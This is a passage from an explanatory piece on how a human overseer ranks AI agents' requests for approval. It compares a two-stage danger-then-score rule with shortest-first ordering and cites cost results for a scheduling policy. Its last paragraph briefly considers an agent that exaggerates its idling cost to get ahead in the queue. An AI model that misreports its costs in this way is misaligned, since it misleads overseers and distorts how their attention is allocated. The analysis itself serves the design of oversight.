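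The two-stage rule also has weaknesses. Its threshold is arbitrary, so a threshold of 10 units would put one harm of 10 units ahead of ten harms of 9 units each with the same deadline. If the first question admits too many requests, the danger group fills up and the remaining requests may wait indefinitely, as the lowest-priority patients do under strict priority. If it admits too few, the second stage won't catch dangerous requests that the first question missed. Shortest first puts a long, puzzling request with a hidden danger last, whereas the American index still ranks a stable-looking patient who needs many tests above one who needs none. One remedy is to pause any agent whose request nobody can assess quickly.

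The proof by Wang and colleagues implies that neither method can always find the best order. Their policy accounts for how tasks delay one another. Its average cost was 2.3% lower with four tasks, and 12.1% lower with 48, than that of a policy that planned each task carefully on its own but ignored such delays. Compared with three simple rules for when an agent should ask, their policy reduced cost by an average of 18% to 31%, even with only three or four tasks.

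The methods differ less if the overseer uses the score only within each stage. In the five-request queue, the danger question picks out the password and the payment run, and the score then puts the deletion ahead of the offer and the formatting question. The loss is 176, the same as in the best order. An agent that exaggerated its idling cost could still move ahead of other requests that can wait, but not ahead of the leaked password.
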